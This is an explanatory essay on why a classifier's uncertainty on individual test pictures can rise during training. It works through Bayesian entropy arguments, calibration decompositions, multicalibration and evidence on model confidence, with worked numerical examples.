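Learning profiles track test pictures rather than the training examples these paths describe. The network never trains on a test picture, so that picture's label can't influence the prediction, and the cause of the second half of the zig-zag is missing.

The rest of the formula still applies, because x can be any picture. A test prediction can change direction if different groups of training pictures dominate at different times. Suppose a test picture has a similarity of 0.2 to each of 50 pictures from class A and a similarity of 1 to each of 5 pictures from class B. Multiplying number, similarity and gap gives a rough measure of each group's pull:

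| | Gap on A pictures | Pull towards A | Gap on B pictures | Pull towards B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.8 | 8 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Late | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The prediction first moves towards A and later towards B, and entropy rises in between. This could be what happens when a misleading cue loses its influence, if the A pictures share the crude cue and the B pictures share the finer one. The two explanations describe the same events at different levels, and both could be right about the corn.

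The formula applies to any network that learns by gradient descent, so it does not predict a particular entropy curve. Entropy could rise and fall several times as the balance of pulls changes. Ren and colleagues expect more complicated paths when the network's measure of similarity changes during training. Researchers could test this explanation by finding the training pictures with the strongest pull when entropy rises, retraining without them, and checking whether the rise disappears. Removing an equal number of random pictures would serve as the control.

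Later work applies the same idea more widely. Ren describes a 2024 study that sorted pairs of training examples by how they affect each other. In "contradictory" pairs, learning one example lowers the network's confidence on the other. The thesis also covers language models, including a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This method can lower the probability of both answers, and Ren attributes this to updates that push an answer's probability down.

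### The network fits wrong labels late

Ren and colleagues gave 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures a wrong label. An untrained network predicted the original label for about 10% of them. Partway through training, at the point where early stopping would end it, the network predicted the original label for around 70%, even though it was being trained on the wrong ones. By the end of training, it had memorised the wrong labels and predicted none of the original ones.

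Memorising a wrong label can also disturb predictions for similar test pictures. Suppose a test picture of a cat is equally similar to 101 training pictures of cats, 100 labelled "cat" and one mislabelled "dog". Early in training, the correctly labelled pictures have a much stronger combined pull on the prediction. Late in training, the gap between prediction and label may be down to 0.001 for each of them, for a combined pull of 0.1. The gap for the mislabelled picture is still close to 1, so its pull is about ten times as strong as that of the others combined. The network becomes less certain that the test picture is a cat, and its prediction keeps moving towards "dog" until it has memorised the wrong label.

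This predicts a late rise in entropy on pictures that the network used to classify correctly and with confidence. The corn photograph doesn't fit that pattern, because the weak networks start out misclassifying it. A wrong label on the test picture itself can't affect entropy.

In the experiment by Iwase and colleagues, the effect of wrong labels was large enough to raise the average test error for a time. With 20% wrong labels, test error fell until about epoch 12, rose until about epoch 41 and then fell again. The rise was larger with 60% wrong labels and absent with none. But a rise in entropy between epochs 12 and 41 would not count as entropy non-monotonicity, because global accuracy was falling. Wrong labels can produce entropy non-monotonicity only if they are rare enough for the network to keep improving overall while it gets worse on a few pictures.

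Conflicting labels are a borderline case. If two nearly identical pictures have different labels and both labels are reasonable, the network should divide its probability between them, as with the Dalmatian and the ball. If one label is a mistake, the network will tend not to learn it at first but to memorise it later.

### Telling the causes apart

Rises in entropy nearly disappear after pretraining, but this fits all four causes and so doesn't distinguish between them. A pretrained network already has finer features, so it can skip the misleading cue. It may detect the soccer ball from the start, in which case entropy falls directly to the level of the split. Its short, gentle training on CIFAR-10 also gives little opportunity for strong pulls or for memorising wrong labels. Kaplun and colleagues suggest "mismatched priors", meaning initial assumptions that don't suit the data, which could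 underlie several of these causes.

Experiments that change the picture, the training set or the labels would be more informative. Researchers have done parts of these experiments, but the measurements in the last column do not include entropy on individual test pictures.

| Cause | Expected entropy curve | Observation that would support it | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading cue | Rises, then falls once the better cue wins | Covering the cue removes the rise | Burgert and colleagues removed cues from photographs and measured accuracy |
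| Second valid label | Rises and stays high | Final probabilities match the split among human labels | Ren and colleagues compared predictions with CIFAR-10H, on pictures the network trained on |
| Pull of other training examples | No fixed shape, possibly several turns | Retraining without the strongest pullers removes the rise | Ren measured how an update on one digit changes the probabilities for others |
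| Wrong training labels | Rises late, after a confident correct answer | Correcting the labels removes the rise | Iwase and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels and measured average test error |

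## Would an ideal reasoner ever become less certain?

The idea of mismatched priors comes from comparing networks with an ideal reasoner, which uses Bayesian inference. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every way the world might be, and revises these probabilities as evidence comes in. Kaplun and colleagues prove that if the prior is correct, the expected entropy of the reasoner's predictions never rises. Real networks' entropy does rise on some pictures, so perhaps their priors are wrong.

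They are cautious about this because the conflict could also mean that the theory is too simple to describe real networks. Still, they suspect a flaw and suggest that profiles might become monotone as training methods improve. They take the smooth profiles of pretrained networks as a sign that pretraining brings a network closer to ideal inference.

The lemma behind this argument is correct, but it concerns an average over many possible worlds. An ideal reasoner with a correct prior can therefore still become less certain about a particular input.

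### Two models without setbacks

Kaplun and colleagues also examine two simpler models of learning from earlier research. Both concern accuracy or error and make no prediction about entropy.

In the first, every picture has a difficulty d and every network a skill s. The network classifies the picture correctly with probability Φ(s − d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. On a picture of difficulty 1, networks with skills of 0, 1 and 2 are right 16%, 50% and 84% of the time. More skill raises accuracy on every picture. The harder of two pictures must also be the same for every network.

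The second is the partitioned manifold, whose inputs fill a d-dimensional cube. The learner divides this cube into n smaller cubes and approximates the true function with a simple linear one in each. The true function has a bounded rate of change, so the error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/d). Halving this bound takes four times as many cubes in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. The bound applies to each input separately because the same assumptions hold throughout the cube.

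Accuracy falls on some pictures, which directly contradicts the skill model. This is less of a problem for the partitioned manifold, because a bound can improve steadily even while performance on single inputs temporarily gets worse.

### Why expected entropy cannot rise

Take one picture, and let pₙ be the reasoner's probabilities for its labels after n pieces of evidence. The next piece could turn out in several ways. Outcome i has probability αᵢ and would change the label probabilities to qᵢ. By the rules of probability,

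pₙ = Σᵢ αᵢ qᵢ

The reasoner's possible new beliefs must average out to its current one. Otherwise, it could predict which way it was about to change its mind, and it should have changed it already.

Entropy is concave, which means that the entropy of an average is at least as large as the average of the entropies. Therefore

H(pₙ) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ H(qᵢ)

The right-hand side is the expected entropy after the next piece of evidence. Averaging both sides over everything the reasoner might have seen so far gives the lemma:

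E[H(pₙ)] ≥ E[H(pₙ₊₁)]

A similar argument shows that expected confidence never falls. If the prior is correct, confidence equals the chance of being right, so expected accuracy never falls either.

The entropy result is standard information theory. *Inference*, a chapter of Paul Penfield's MIT lecture notes (2004), points out that an observation usually reduces uncertainty, but not always. Only the average uncertainty over all possible observations is certain not to rise.

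One of Penfield's examples is a genetic test for Huntington's disease. About 1 in 10,000 people carry the gene. Suppose the test is positive for 99% of carriers and 2% of everyone else. For someone with no family history, a positive result raises the probability of carrying the gene from 0.01% to 0.49%. Entropy rises about thirtyfold, from 0.0015 to 0.045 bits, even though the reasoning is correct. Averaged over positive and negative results, entropy falls to 0.0009 bits.

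### One clue about the corn

The same thing can happen with the corn photograph. Kaplun and colleagues don't work through such a case, so the numbers here are invented.

Suppose the reasoner gives honeycomb a probability of 0.9 and corn 0.1. This prior is correct, because a tenth of pictures that look like this one show corn. The reasoner then gets a clue that points to the right label 80% of the time.

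- If the clue points to corn, the probability of corn rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 0.31, and entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.89 bits.
- If the clue points to honeycomb, the probability of corn falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72), or 0.03, and entropy falls to 0.18 bits.

When the picture shows corn, the first outcome has a probability of 0.8, so expected entropy is 0.8 × 0.89 + 0.2 × 0.18, or 0.75 bits. When it shows a honeycomb, expected entropy is 0.32 bits. Only a tenth of the pictures show corn, so the overall average is 0.36 bits, which is lower than the original 0.47, as the lemma requires.

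Further independent clues of the same quality give a complete curve:

| Number of clues | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected entropy if it is corn (bits) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Expected entropy if it is a honeycomb (bits) | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Average over both (bits) | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

On corn, entropy rises and then falls, which is the pattern Kaplun and colleagues describe for the real photograph. A sound reasoner tends to become less certain on inputs where it was confident and wrong, because it usually begins to doubt the wrong answer before it becomes confident in the right one. If the evidence is strong enough, it can switch to the right answer without first becoming less certain. For example, a single clue that is right 99% of the time would lower expected entropy on corn from 0.47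 to 0.41 bits.

Accuracy can also fall on some inputs while rising overall. Before any clues, the reasoner labels every honeycomb correctly and every piece of corn incorrectly. After two clues, it correctly labels 64% of the corn but only 96% of the honeycombs. Its overall accuracy rises from 90% to 92.8%.

This shows a gap between the paper's lemma and its definition of entropy monotonicity. The definition requires that expected entropy not rise on any individual picture, averaging only over the randomness of training. The lemma also averages over the different labels the picture might have had. In the experiments, the corn photograph shows corn in every run, so training with more seeds averages over the randomness of training but not over the possibility that the photograph shows a honeycomb.

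So a rise in entropy on selected pictures does not by itself show that a network's prior is wrong. Neither does the effect of pretraining. A correct prior only has to match the frequencies, so it can still be vague. Someone who can see the individual kernels may start at 0.99 for corn, and that prior can be just as correct as the one in the example. Pretraining could therefore reduce the number of rises by supplying more information, even if the original prior was correct.

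### An ambiguous input

An ideal reasoner can become less certain about something truly ambiguous, as well as about something with one right answer, like the corn picture. A well-known example involves learning curves, which plot performance against the amount of training data. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) reports that a Bayesian reasoner with a correct prior never gets worse with more data on average over all the problems the prior allows, but it can get worse on a single problem.

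Their example, which they credit to Grünwald and Kotłowski, is a fair coin. The reasoner doesn't know that the coin is fair and considers every possible bias equally likely. It first gives heads a probability of 0.5, which happens to be right. After one flip it gives 2/3 to whichever side came up, so its expected log loss has to rise.

Loog and Viering discuss only the loss, but the entropy is easy to calculate as well. After h heads in n flips, the reasoner gives heads a probability of (h + 1) / (n + 2). For a fair coin, the expected values are:

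| Flips seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next prediction (bits) | 1 | 0.918 | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| Log loss on the next flip (bits) | 1 | 1.085 | 1.104 | 1.103 | 1.056 |

After the first two flips, the reasoner is too certain. Its entropy then climbs back towards 1 bit while its loss improves. A picture with two valid labels, such as the Dalmatian with the soccer ball, is a similar case.

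Training a neural network to minimise log loss doesn't use an explicit prior. It is closer to maximum likelihood, which picks the model that makes the training data most probable. Sellke and Yin (2025) prove in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* that this method can avoid such a setback. When it fits a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread, its expected log loss falls with every additional data point, once there are enough points for that loss to be finite. This holds for every true mean and spread, not just on average across them. But the result concerns average loss in a simple family of models, so it doesn't rule out a neural network's entropy rising on a single input.

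### More training is not more evidence

The lemma compares a reasoner's beliefs before and after it receives more evidence, but the profile experiments varied training time. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing from seeing the same pictures again, so its beliefs would stop changing after the first epoch.

A larger network can represent different functions and may favour different ones, which amounts to a different prior, so it also isn't the same reasoner with more evidence. Even if two reasoners have correct priors, the lemma doesn't relate their entropies. The closest practical match to one reasoner gaining evidence would be to train the same architecture on increasingly large samples of new pictures, long enough on each sample for the predictions to settle.

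### What a wrong prior does

A mismatched prior can make even the average entropy rise. Suppose the reasoner still gives corn a probability of 0.1, but half of the pictures it sees show corn. After one clue, average entropy is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.32, or about 0.53 bits, up from 0.47. The average rises only if corn makes up more than about 35% of the pictures, so checking for a rise would miss a prior that is wrong by a factor of three.

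A wrong prior can also do harm while the reasoner becomes steadily more certain. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian method for predicting a numerical quantity, and it expresses its uncertainty as a variance. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) explains that this variance falls with every added training point, even before any averaging. The variance depends on the positions of the training points but not on their values, so surprising data can't increase it. This holds even when the method's assumptions are wrong, as long as those assumptions stay fixed.

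*Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models* shows that the error can still grow with more data when the learner's assumptions don't match the process that generated the data. If the inputs have many dimensions, the error can rise to several peaks as data is added. If they have fewer dimensions and the learner assumes too little noise, the learning curve has long flat stretches. As the error rises toward a peak, the learner's stated uncertainty still falls, so uncertainty that never rises doesn't prove that the prior is good.

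Loog and Viering describe another case, from work by Grünwald and van Ommen on Bayesian linear regression. A coin toss decides whether each data point comes from the assumed model or sits at a fixed location without noise. The reasoner assumes all points are equally noisy, and its squared error rises to a broad peak as data accumulates. Giving each observation less weight than Bayes' rule calls for reduces the peak.

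*When Ignorance is Bliss* shows that even with a uniform prior, which seems to assume very little, updating on a small sample can lead to worse decisions than ignoring the new information.

### What would show a flaw

The tests that follow apply these results to classifiers, which goes beyond what Kaplun and colleagues do. The simplest test is to choose pictures by what the earlier network predicted, such as all those to which it gave a confidence of about 0.9, and see whether their average entropy rises. The lemma still applies to such a group, because the reasoner's current beliefs are part of what it already knows. The lemma does not apply to pictures chosen by their true label or by how much their entropy later rose. Choosing pictures with a high non-monotonicity score for entropy selects for such rises.

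One can also count how often the probability of the network's original label later falls to 0.5 or less. If a sound reasoner gives a label 0.9, the probability left for the other labels must still average 0.1 after new evidence arrives. The original label can therefore fall to 0.5 or less on at most 20% of such pictures, because 20% × 0.5 uses up the full 0.1. In the corn example, this happens on 10% of the pictures after two clues. If it happened on 40% of a network's pictures, that would be too often to fit its stated probabilities. The error would probably lie in the earlier network, which had been too confident, and not in the later one that became less certain.

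Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, offer a test that uses the whole path. With two labels at probabilities p and 1 − p, movement is the sum of the squared changes in p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). For a sound reasoner, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. In the corn example, the expected movement from one clue is 0.015, and expected uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.090 to 0.075.

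Repeated reversals quickly use up the permitted movement. If the probability starts at 0.9, total movement can't exceed 0.09 on average, because uncertainty can't fall below zero. A picture whose probability goes from 0.9 to 0.5 and back twice contributes 0.64, so at most 14% of pictures that start at 0.9 could behave this way. Much of the movement in a real network may come from random fluctuations between checkpoints. These also depart from ideal reasoning, but they are weak evidence about the network's prior.

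*Martingale Score* (2025) describes a related test for language models. It checks whether a model's first stated belief predicts the direction in which that belief changes after further reasoning or new evidence. For a sound reasoner, it shouldn't. If beliefs that start high tend to rise further, the model is entrenching its first opinion. The opposite tendency would be more relevant for image classifiers, since an early network that is too confident would have to lower its highest probabilities later.

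All of these tests substitute many pictures for the theory's many possible worlds. This works best when the network's mistakes on different pictures are unrelated. Suppose a reasoner correctly believes there is a 10% chance that a camera distorts every texture it photographs. If the camera turns out to be faulty, the reasoner may have to revise its predictions for thousands of pictures at once, and it would then fail the tests even though its prior was correct. A large cluster of similar reversals is therefore weaker evidence of a flaw than the same number of reversals spread over unrelated pictures.

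## Can a model be well calibrated while its confidence falls on some inputs?

A model can be well calibrated while its confidence falls on some inputs, because calibration depends on how closely probabilities match frequencies across groups of inputs. A better model may separate a few doubtful inputs from the easy ones that a weaker model grouped them with, and its confidence on the doubtful ones should then be lower.

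### One hundred inputs

Suppose there are 100 pictures, 90 of cats and 10 of dogs. Model A gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on all of them. Model B gives "cat" a probability of 1 on 85 pictures, 0.5 on 10 and 0 on 5.

| Pictures | Cats among them | A: probability of "cat" | A: entropy (bits) | B: probability of "cat" | B: entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 85 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 1 | 0 |
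| 10 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.9 (average) | 0.10 (average) |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, so both have an ECE of zero. A is right on 90 pictures. B is right on 90 pictures outside the tied group and, on average, on five of the ten tied ones, for an expected total of 95. B's mean entropy is also much lower than A's. But on the ten tied pictures, confidence falls from 0.9 in A to 0.5 in B, and entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit.

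A gave every picture a probability of 0.9 for "cat", and B's probabilities for "cat" average 0.9. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, calls one calibrated forecast "at least as refined" as another when its probabilities average out to the other's in this way. An ideal reasoner's later beliefs average out to its earlier ones in the same way, so B could be A after more evidence.

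Entropy can rise on most inputs and still meet the condition. A third calibrated model could give "cat" a probability of 0.89 on 91% of the pictures in a larger set of the same kind, and 1 on the rest. Entropy would rise on that 91%, though only from 0.47 to 0.50 bits, and the mean would fall slightly, to 0.45 bits.

### Mean entropy equals mean log loss

A's log loss is 0.15 bits on each cat and 3.32 bits on each dog, which averages 0.47 bits over the 100 pictures. Its mean entropy is also 0.47 bits. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show why average log loss and mean entropy must be equal for any fully calibrated model.

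Take all the inputs that receive the same list of probabilities q. Calibration means that label k is the true one for a share qₖ of them. The log loss is −log₂ qₖ each time this happens, so the average log loss in the group is

Σₖ qₖ × (−log₂ qₖ) = H(q)

The right-hand side is the entropy of the list. Averaging over all the groups gives

mean log loss = mean softmax entropy

If two models are both calibrated, the one with the lower log loss therefore has the lower mean entropy. The equation holds on average, so entropy and loss can differ on a single input. On a picture of a dog, for example, A has an entropy of 0.47 bits and a loss of 3.32 bits.

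If there are only two labels, the equation holds whenever confidence is calibrated, but with three or more, the probabilities of the lower-ranked labels must also match their frequencies. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that recalibrating 45 language-model checkpoints improved log loss by less than 0.34%, so the equation is probably a good approximation for those models.

Higher accuracy alone does not guarantee lower mean entropy. Suppose one calibrated model has a confidence of 1 on 60 inputs and 0.5 on another 40, while a second has a confidence of 0.82 on all 100. The second is more accurate, at 82% against 80%, and its mean confidence is higher by the same amount because a calibrated model's mean confidence equals its accuracy. But its mean entropy is also higher, at 0.68 bits against 0.40. So even on average, which model is more certain can depend on whether we measure certainty by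 confidence or entropy.

### Three parts of the loss

The log loss of any classifier, calibrated or not, has three parts. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, write it as

E[−log S_Y] = E[KL(C‖S)] + I(Y; X | S) + H(Y | X)

X is the input, Y is its true label, and S is the model's list of probabilities. C lists how often each label actually occurs among inputs that receive the same S.

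- **Calibration error**, KL(C‖S), is the extra loss from using the probabilities S when the frequencies are C. It is zero if they match.
- **Missed information**, I(Y; X | S), is what the input could still reveal about the label to someone who has only the model's output.
- **Irreducible uncertainty**, H(Y | X), is the average entropy of the label's true probabilities given the input.

In the cats and dogs example, suppose B's probabilities are the true ones. The table also includes an overconfident version of A, which gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 on every picture.

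| Model (all values in bits) | Calibration error | Missed information | Irreducible uncertainty | Log loss | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Overconfident A | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Replacing the overconfident model with B cuts log loss by 85% but slightly raises mean entropy, so average certainty can fall when a better model also corrects overconfidence. A better model is guaranteed to be more certain on average only if both it and the model it replaces are calibrated.

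Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that recalibration can remove only the calibration error. Temperature scaling could lower the overconfident model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.9, but it would do so on every picture, because a correction that depends only on the model's output can't distinguish between inputs with the same output.

Bröcker credits DeGroot and Fienberg with a similar decomposition for two labels in 1982 and extends it to any finite number of labels. That version has one term for calibration error, one for the overall uncertainty of the labels, and one for everything else. Later work, including a 2015 paper by Kull and Flach, separated missed information from irreducible uncertainty. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) calls the sum of these two the refinement error. The split into calibration error, missed information and irreducible uncertainty works for any proper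 loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest when the model outputs the true probabilities. Another common example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probabilities and the outcome.

### Errors that cancel

A model that is well calibrated on average can also be far off on individual inputs. The two coins both get a forecast of 50%, but one lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls the loss from giving the same forecast to inputs with different true probabilities the grouping loss. For log loss, it is the missed information in the table above. For the two-outcome Brier score, it is the variance of the true probabilities among inputs with the same forecast, which is 0.4² = 0.16 for the two coins.

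A classifier can have the best possible accuracy and still have grouping loss. Suppose a label's true probability is 0.6 on half of the inputs and 1 on the other half. A classifier that gives the label a probability of 0.8 on every input always predicts the more probable label, so no classifier could be more accurate. But its probabilities are too high on the first half and too low on the second.

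Computing the grouping loss exactly would require the true probabilities, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound without them. They group inputs by confidence and use half of the data to divide each group into regions. Then they compare accuracy between regions on the other half. If a group with a confidence of 0.7 splits into two equal regions with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss in that group is at least 0.01 by the Brier score. The method subtracts differences caused by sampling noise and wide confidence bins, but it misses any variation inside a region.

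They tested 15 pretrained image networks and found substantial grouping loss in most of them on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. After recalibration, one network, ConvNeXt Tiny, was well calibrated on average but still strongly overconfident on one part of the pictures and underconfident on the rest. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, they found little or no grouping loss. They also tested a language model that sorted questions by topic, and found clear grouping loss on topics it had not trained on but no evidence of any on familiar ones.

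These results suggest that cancelling errors are mostly a problem with unfamiliar data. But a lower bound near zero can't show that the errors are absent, especially if they affect only a few scattered pictures, which could easily include the corn photograph.

### Calibration within groups

If calibration over all inputs can hide errors, an obvious remedy is to require it within smaller groups as well. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, named this multicalibration. For two labels, 0 and 1, a model is multicalibrated to within α if

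|P(y = 1 | x is in G, p(x) = v) − v| ≤ α

for every group G on a chosen list and every probability v that the model outputs, apart from cases with too few inputs to matter. The groups may overlap, so one question can count as both "medicine" and "law".

The groups must be identifiable before the outcome is known. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecast of a 0.8 probability of rain on each of ten days, eight of which turn out wet. The probability looks far too high for the two sunny days, but nobody could have picked those days out in advance. For the same reason, collecting the pictures a classifier got wrong can't show that it is miscalibrated.

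An algorithm can achieve multicalibration by repeatedly finding a group and an output probability where the average prediction is off by more than the permitted amount, then shifting those predictions to the observed frequency. Each shift reduces the squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process must end.

In the cat example, suppose the 15 pictures that B does not label "certainly a cat" are all blurred. Only 5 of them show cats, but A gives each a probability of 0.9. Calibrating A separately on blurred and sharp pictures changes this probability to 0.33 for blurred pictures and 1 for sharp ones. Mean entropy falls from 0.47 to 0.14 bits, but entropy on the blurred pictures rises from 0.47 to 0.92 bits because the calibration corrects A's hidden overconfidence on them.

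Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated model always exists and need not be much more complex than the rules that define the groups. They also proved that any model can be converted into a multicalibrated one without losing accuracy, measured by squared distance from the true probabilities. According to *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023), the conversion can only lower any proper loss, including log loss.

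Calibrating a model within many groups of inputs takes more computation and data than calibrating it overall. Searching a rich family of groups for a hidden calibration error can be as hard as finding a rule in that family that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that the data required can grow with the cube of the desired precision, compared with the square for ordinary calibration, so halving the permitted error can take about eight times as much data instead of four times as much.

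Post-processing for multicalibration may not always be worth the effort. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* reports that models which are well calibrated from the start tend to be fairly well multicalibrated too, but its largest models had only 90 million parameters. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a multicalibration method that Meta applies to hundreds of models. In live comparisons, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard correction based on the score alone, on 24 of 27 models.

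#### Tests on large language models

Language models answer such varied questions that overconfidence on some seems likely to cancel out underconfidence on others. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) point out that a score that is perfectly calibrated overall could be too low for answers about US state capitals and too high for citations of mathematical papers.

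Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found this kind of cancellation within a single topic. They used a separate predictor to estimate whether each answer from Qwen3-8B, an open language model, was correct, and had already calibrated it by topic. On one set of computer-security answers, its average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, which looks fine. The researchers then separated the answers by whether the model's written reasoning considered several plausible options:

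| Written reasoning | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Considered several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Did not | 76.4% | 90.6% |

The second row covers only 53 answers, and the researchers picked this case as an illustration, so gaps this large may be unusual. Across four sets of questions, adding groups based on the reasoning reduced the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using groups based on topic alone.

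Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for miscalibrated regions without specifying groups in advance. They trained a small network to place inputs close together when a language model's confidence was wrong in the same direction on them, then averaged the errors of neighbouring inputs. They tested 12 models on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 model-dataset combinations, calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than over the whole test set. Those regions contained 41% of the test inputs on average.

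In several model families, this unevenness increased with model size. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that larger models may improve faster in some subjects than in others, and that their confidence may rise to match the improvement in only some subjects. Their results concern the gap between confidence and correctness, so they don't show on which inputs confidence fell as the models grew.

Confidence and accuracy diverge more clearly on questions with more than one correct answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) reports that language models become more accurate but less confident as the number of correct answers rises. If a model alternates between two correct answers, each appears in about half of its responses, so a confidence score based on agreement between responses will be around 0.5 even though the model is always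 right. The drop in confidence was larger in bigger models, which alternated among more of the correct answers. The methods that gave the best calibration on single-answer questions failed on a mixture of single-answer and multiple-answer questions.

This resembles the photograph of a Dalmatian with a soccer ball, where a better classifier can reasonably divide its probability between two labels. The divided probability makes the model underconfident if a grader accepts either label, but the model may be well calibrated if only the official label counts. The paper's remedy is to add the probabilities of several likely answers instead of using only the highest.

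### Checking a single input

If the groups keep shrinking, each input eventually becomes its own group. Fedorova and colleagues note that only the true probabilities would then satisfy multicalibration. This requirement cannot be checked with one label per input.

Suppose a model gives a picture a 0.5 probability of showing corn. The difference between the label and the prediction is 0.5 if the label is "corn", which counts as 1, and −0.5 if it is "honeycomb", which counts as 0. Neither result shows whether 0.5 was the right probability. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar express this as a variance of η(1 − η) for a single label, where η is the true probability. At η = 0.5 the standard deviation is 0.5, as large as the biggest error the model could have made. Averaging over 100 similar pictures reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, but the average can't show whether the probability was right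 for any single picture.

Collecting more pictures does not reveal whether a calibrated model's confidence is right for each picture. In one imaginary world, every picture is truly ambiguous, and a coin toss decides its label each time someone labels it. In another, a single coin toss fixed each picture's label permanently, so its true probability is 0 or 1. If every picture appears only once in a dataset, no test on that data can distinguish the two worlds. A model that always outputs 0.5 is calibrated in both, but it gives the true probability for every picture in the first world and is off by 0.5 on every picture in the second.

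Perez-Lebel and colleagues, citing Vovk and colleagues (2005) and Barber (2020), state that it is impossible to estimate the true probabilities of individual inputs, or guarantee anything about them, without further assumptions. Zhao and colleagues found a similar limit for forecasts of continuous quantities.

Assumptions can make the problem easier. For example, if similar pictures have similar true probabilities, we can learn about one picture from its neighbours, and we can rule out the world of fixed random labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's method relies on this kind of regularity. But it is hard to check whether the regularity holds for a particular picture, and an unusual picture has few close neighbours.

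Repeated human labels, like those in CIFAR-10H, would reveal which of the two worlds is real. People would all give a picture the same label if its label is fixed, but would disagree if it is random. Perez-Lebel and colleagues mention several labels per input as a special setting in which the true probabilities can be estimated. Even ten labels are useful, because if the true probability of "cat" is 0.5, at least nine out of ten independent labels will be "cat" only about 1% of the time. With 50 labels, the standard error of the estimated probability is at most 0.07.

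These labels measure how often people choose an answer, which may differ from how often it is correct. People can all make the same mistake, and on a hard exam question their disagreement may reflect ignorance rather than ambiguity. When several answers are valid, Hu and colleagues recommend comparing a language model's range of answers with a reference distribution, but they caution that the result depends on how that reference is defined.

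Having several people label each picture could show whether model B's uncertainty is justified for the ten pictures it rates as equally likely to be a cat or a dog. If the labelers agree on every picture, and five show cats and five show dogs, B is still perfectly calibrated, but its predictions miss one bit of information about each picture.

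## Do better models become more or less confident on average?

If two models are calibrated, the more accurate one must be more confident on average. But training can raise or lower confidence without changing accuracy, so in real models average confidence may rise faster than accuracy, rise more slowly, or fall.

Most studies report accuracy and ECE rather than average confidence. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so these two figures give a range for it. For example, a model with an accuracy of 80% and an ECE of 0.05 has an average confidence between 75% and 85%. If the model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence is 85%.

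### Image models: from overconfidence to underconfidence

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that confidence had risen faster than accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. When they varied a ResNet's depth and width separately, expected calibration error (ECE) grew substantially as either increased.

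The mechanism they proposed is that a network that already classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly can still lower its log loss by becoming more confident. Suppose there are two labels and the network gives 0.9 to the true one on every training picture. Doubling all the raw scores raises this to 0.988 and cuts the training loss from 0.15 to 0.02 bits. But suppose the network also gives 0.9 to its chosen label on every test picture, and 27% of those choices are wrong. Doubling the scores then leaves accuracy the same but raises the loss on each misclassified picture from 3.3 to 6.4 bits, and the average test loss from 1.0 to 1.7 bits.

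In a real training run on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test log loss got worse. A larger network can fit its training pictures more closely, so it has more opportunity to become overconfident. Guo and colleagues also found that increasing weight decay kept improving calibration well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy, but they did not claim that any of these factors caused the miscalibration.

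Four years later, the trend looked much weaker. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured the calibration of 180 models from 16 families. Some of the most accurate models were also among the best calibrated, notably the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, neither of which relies on convolutions.

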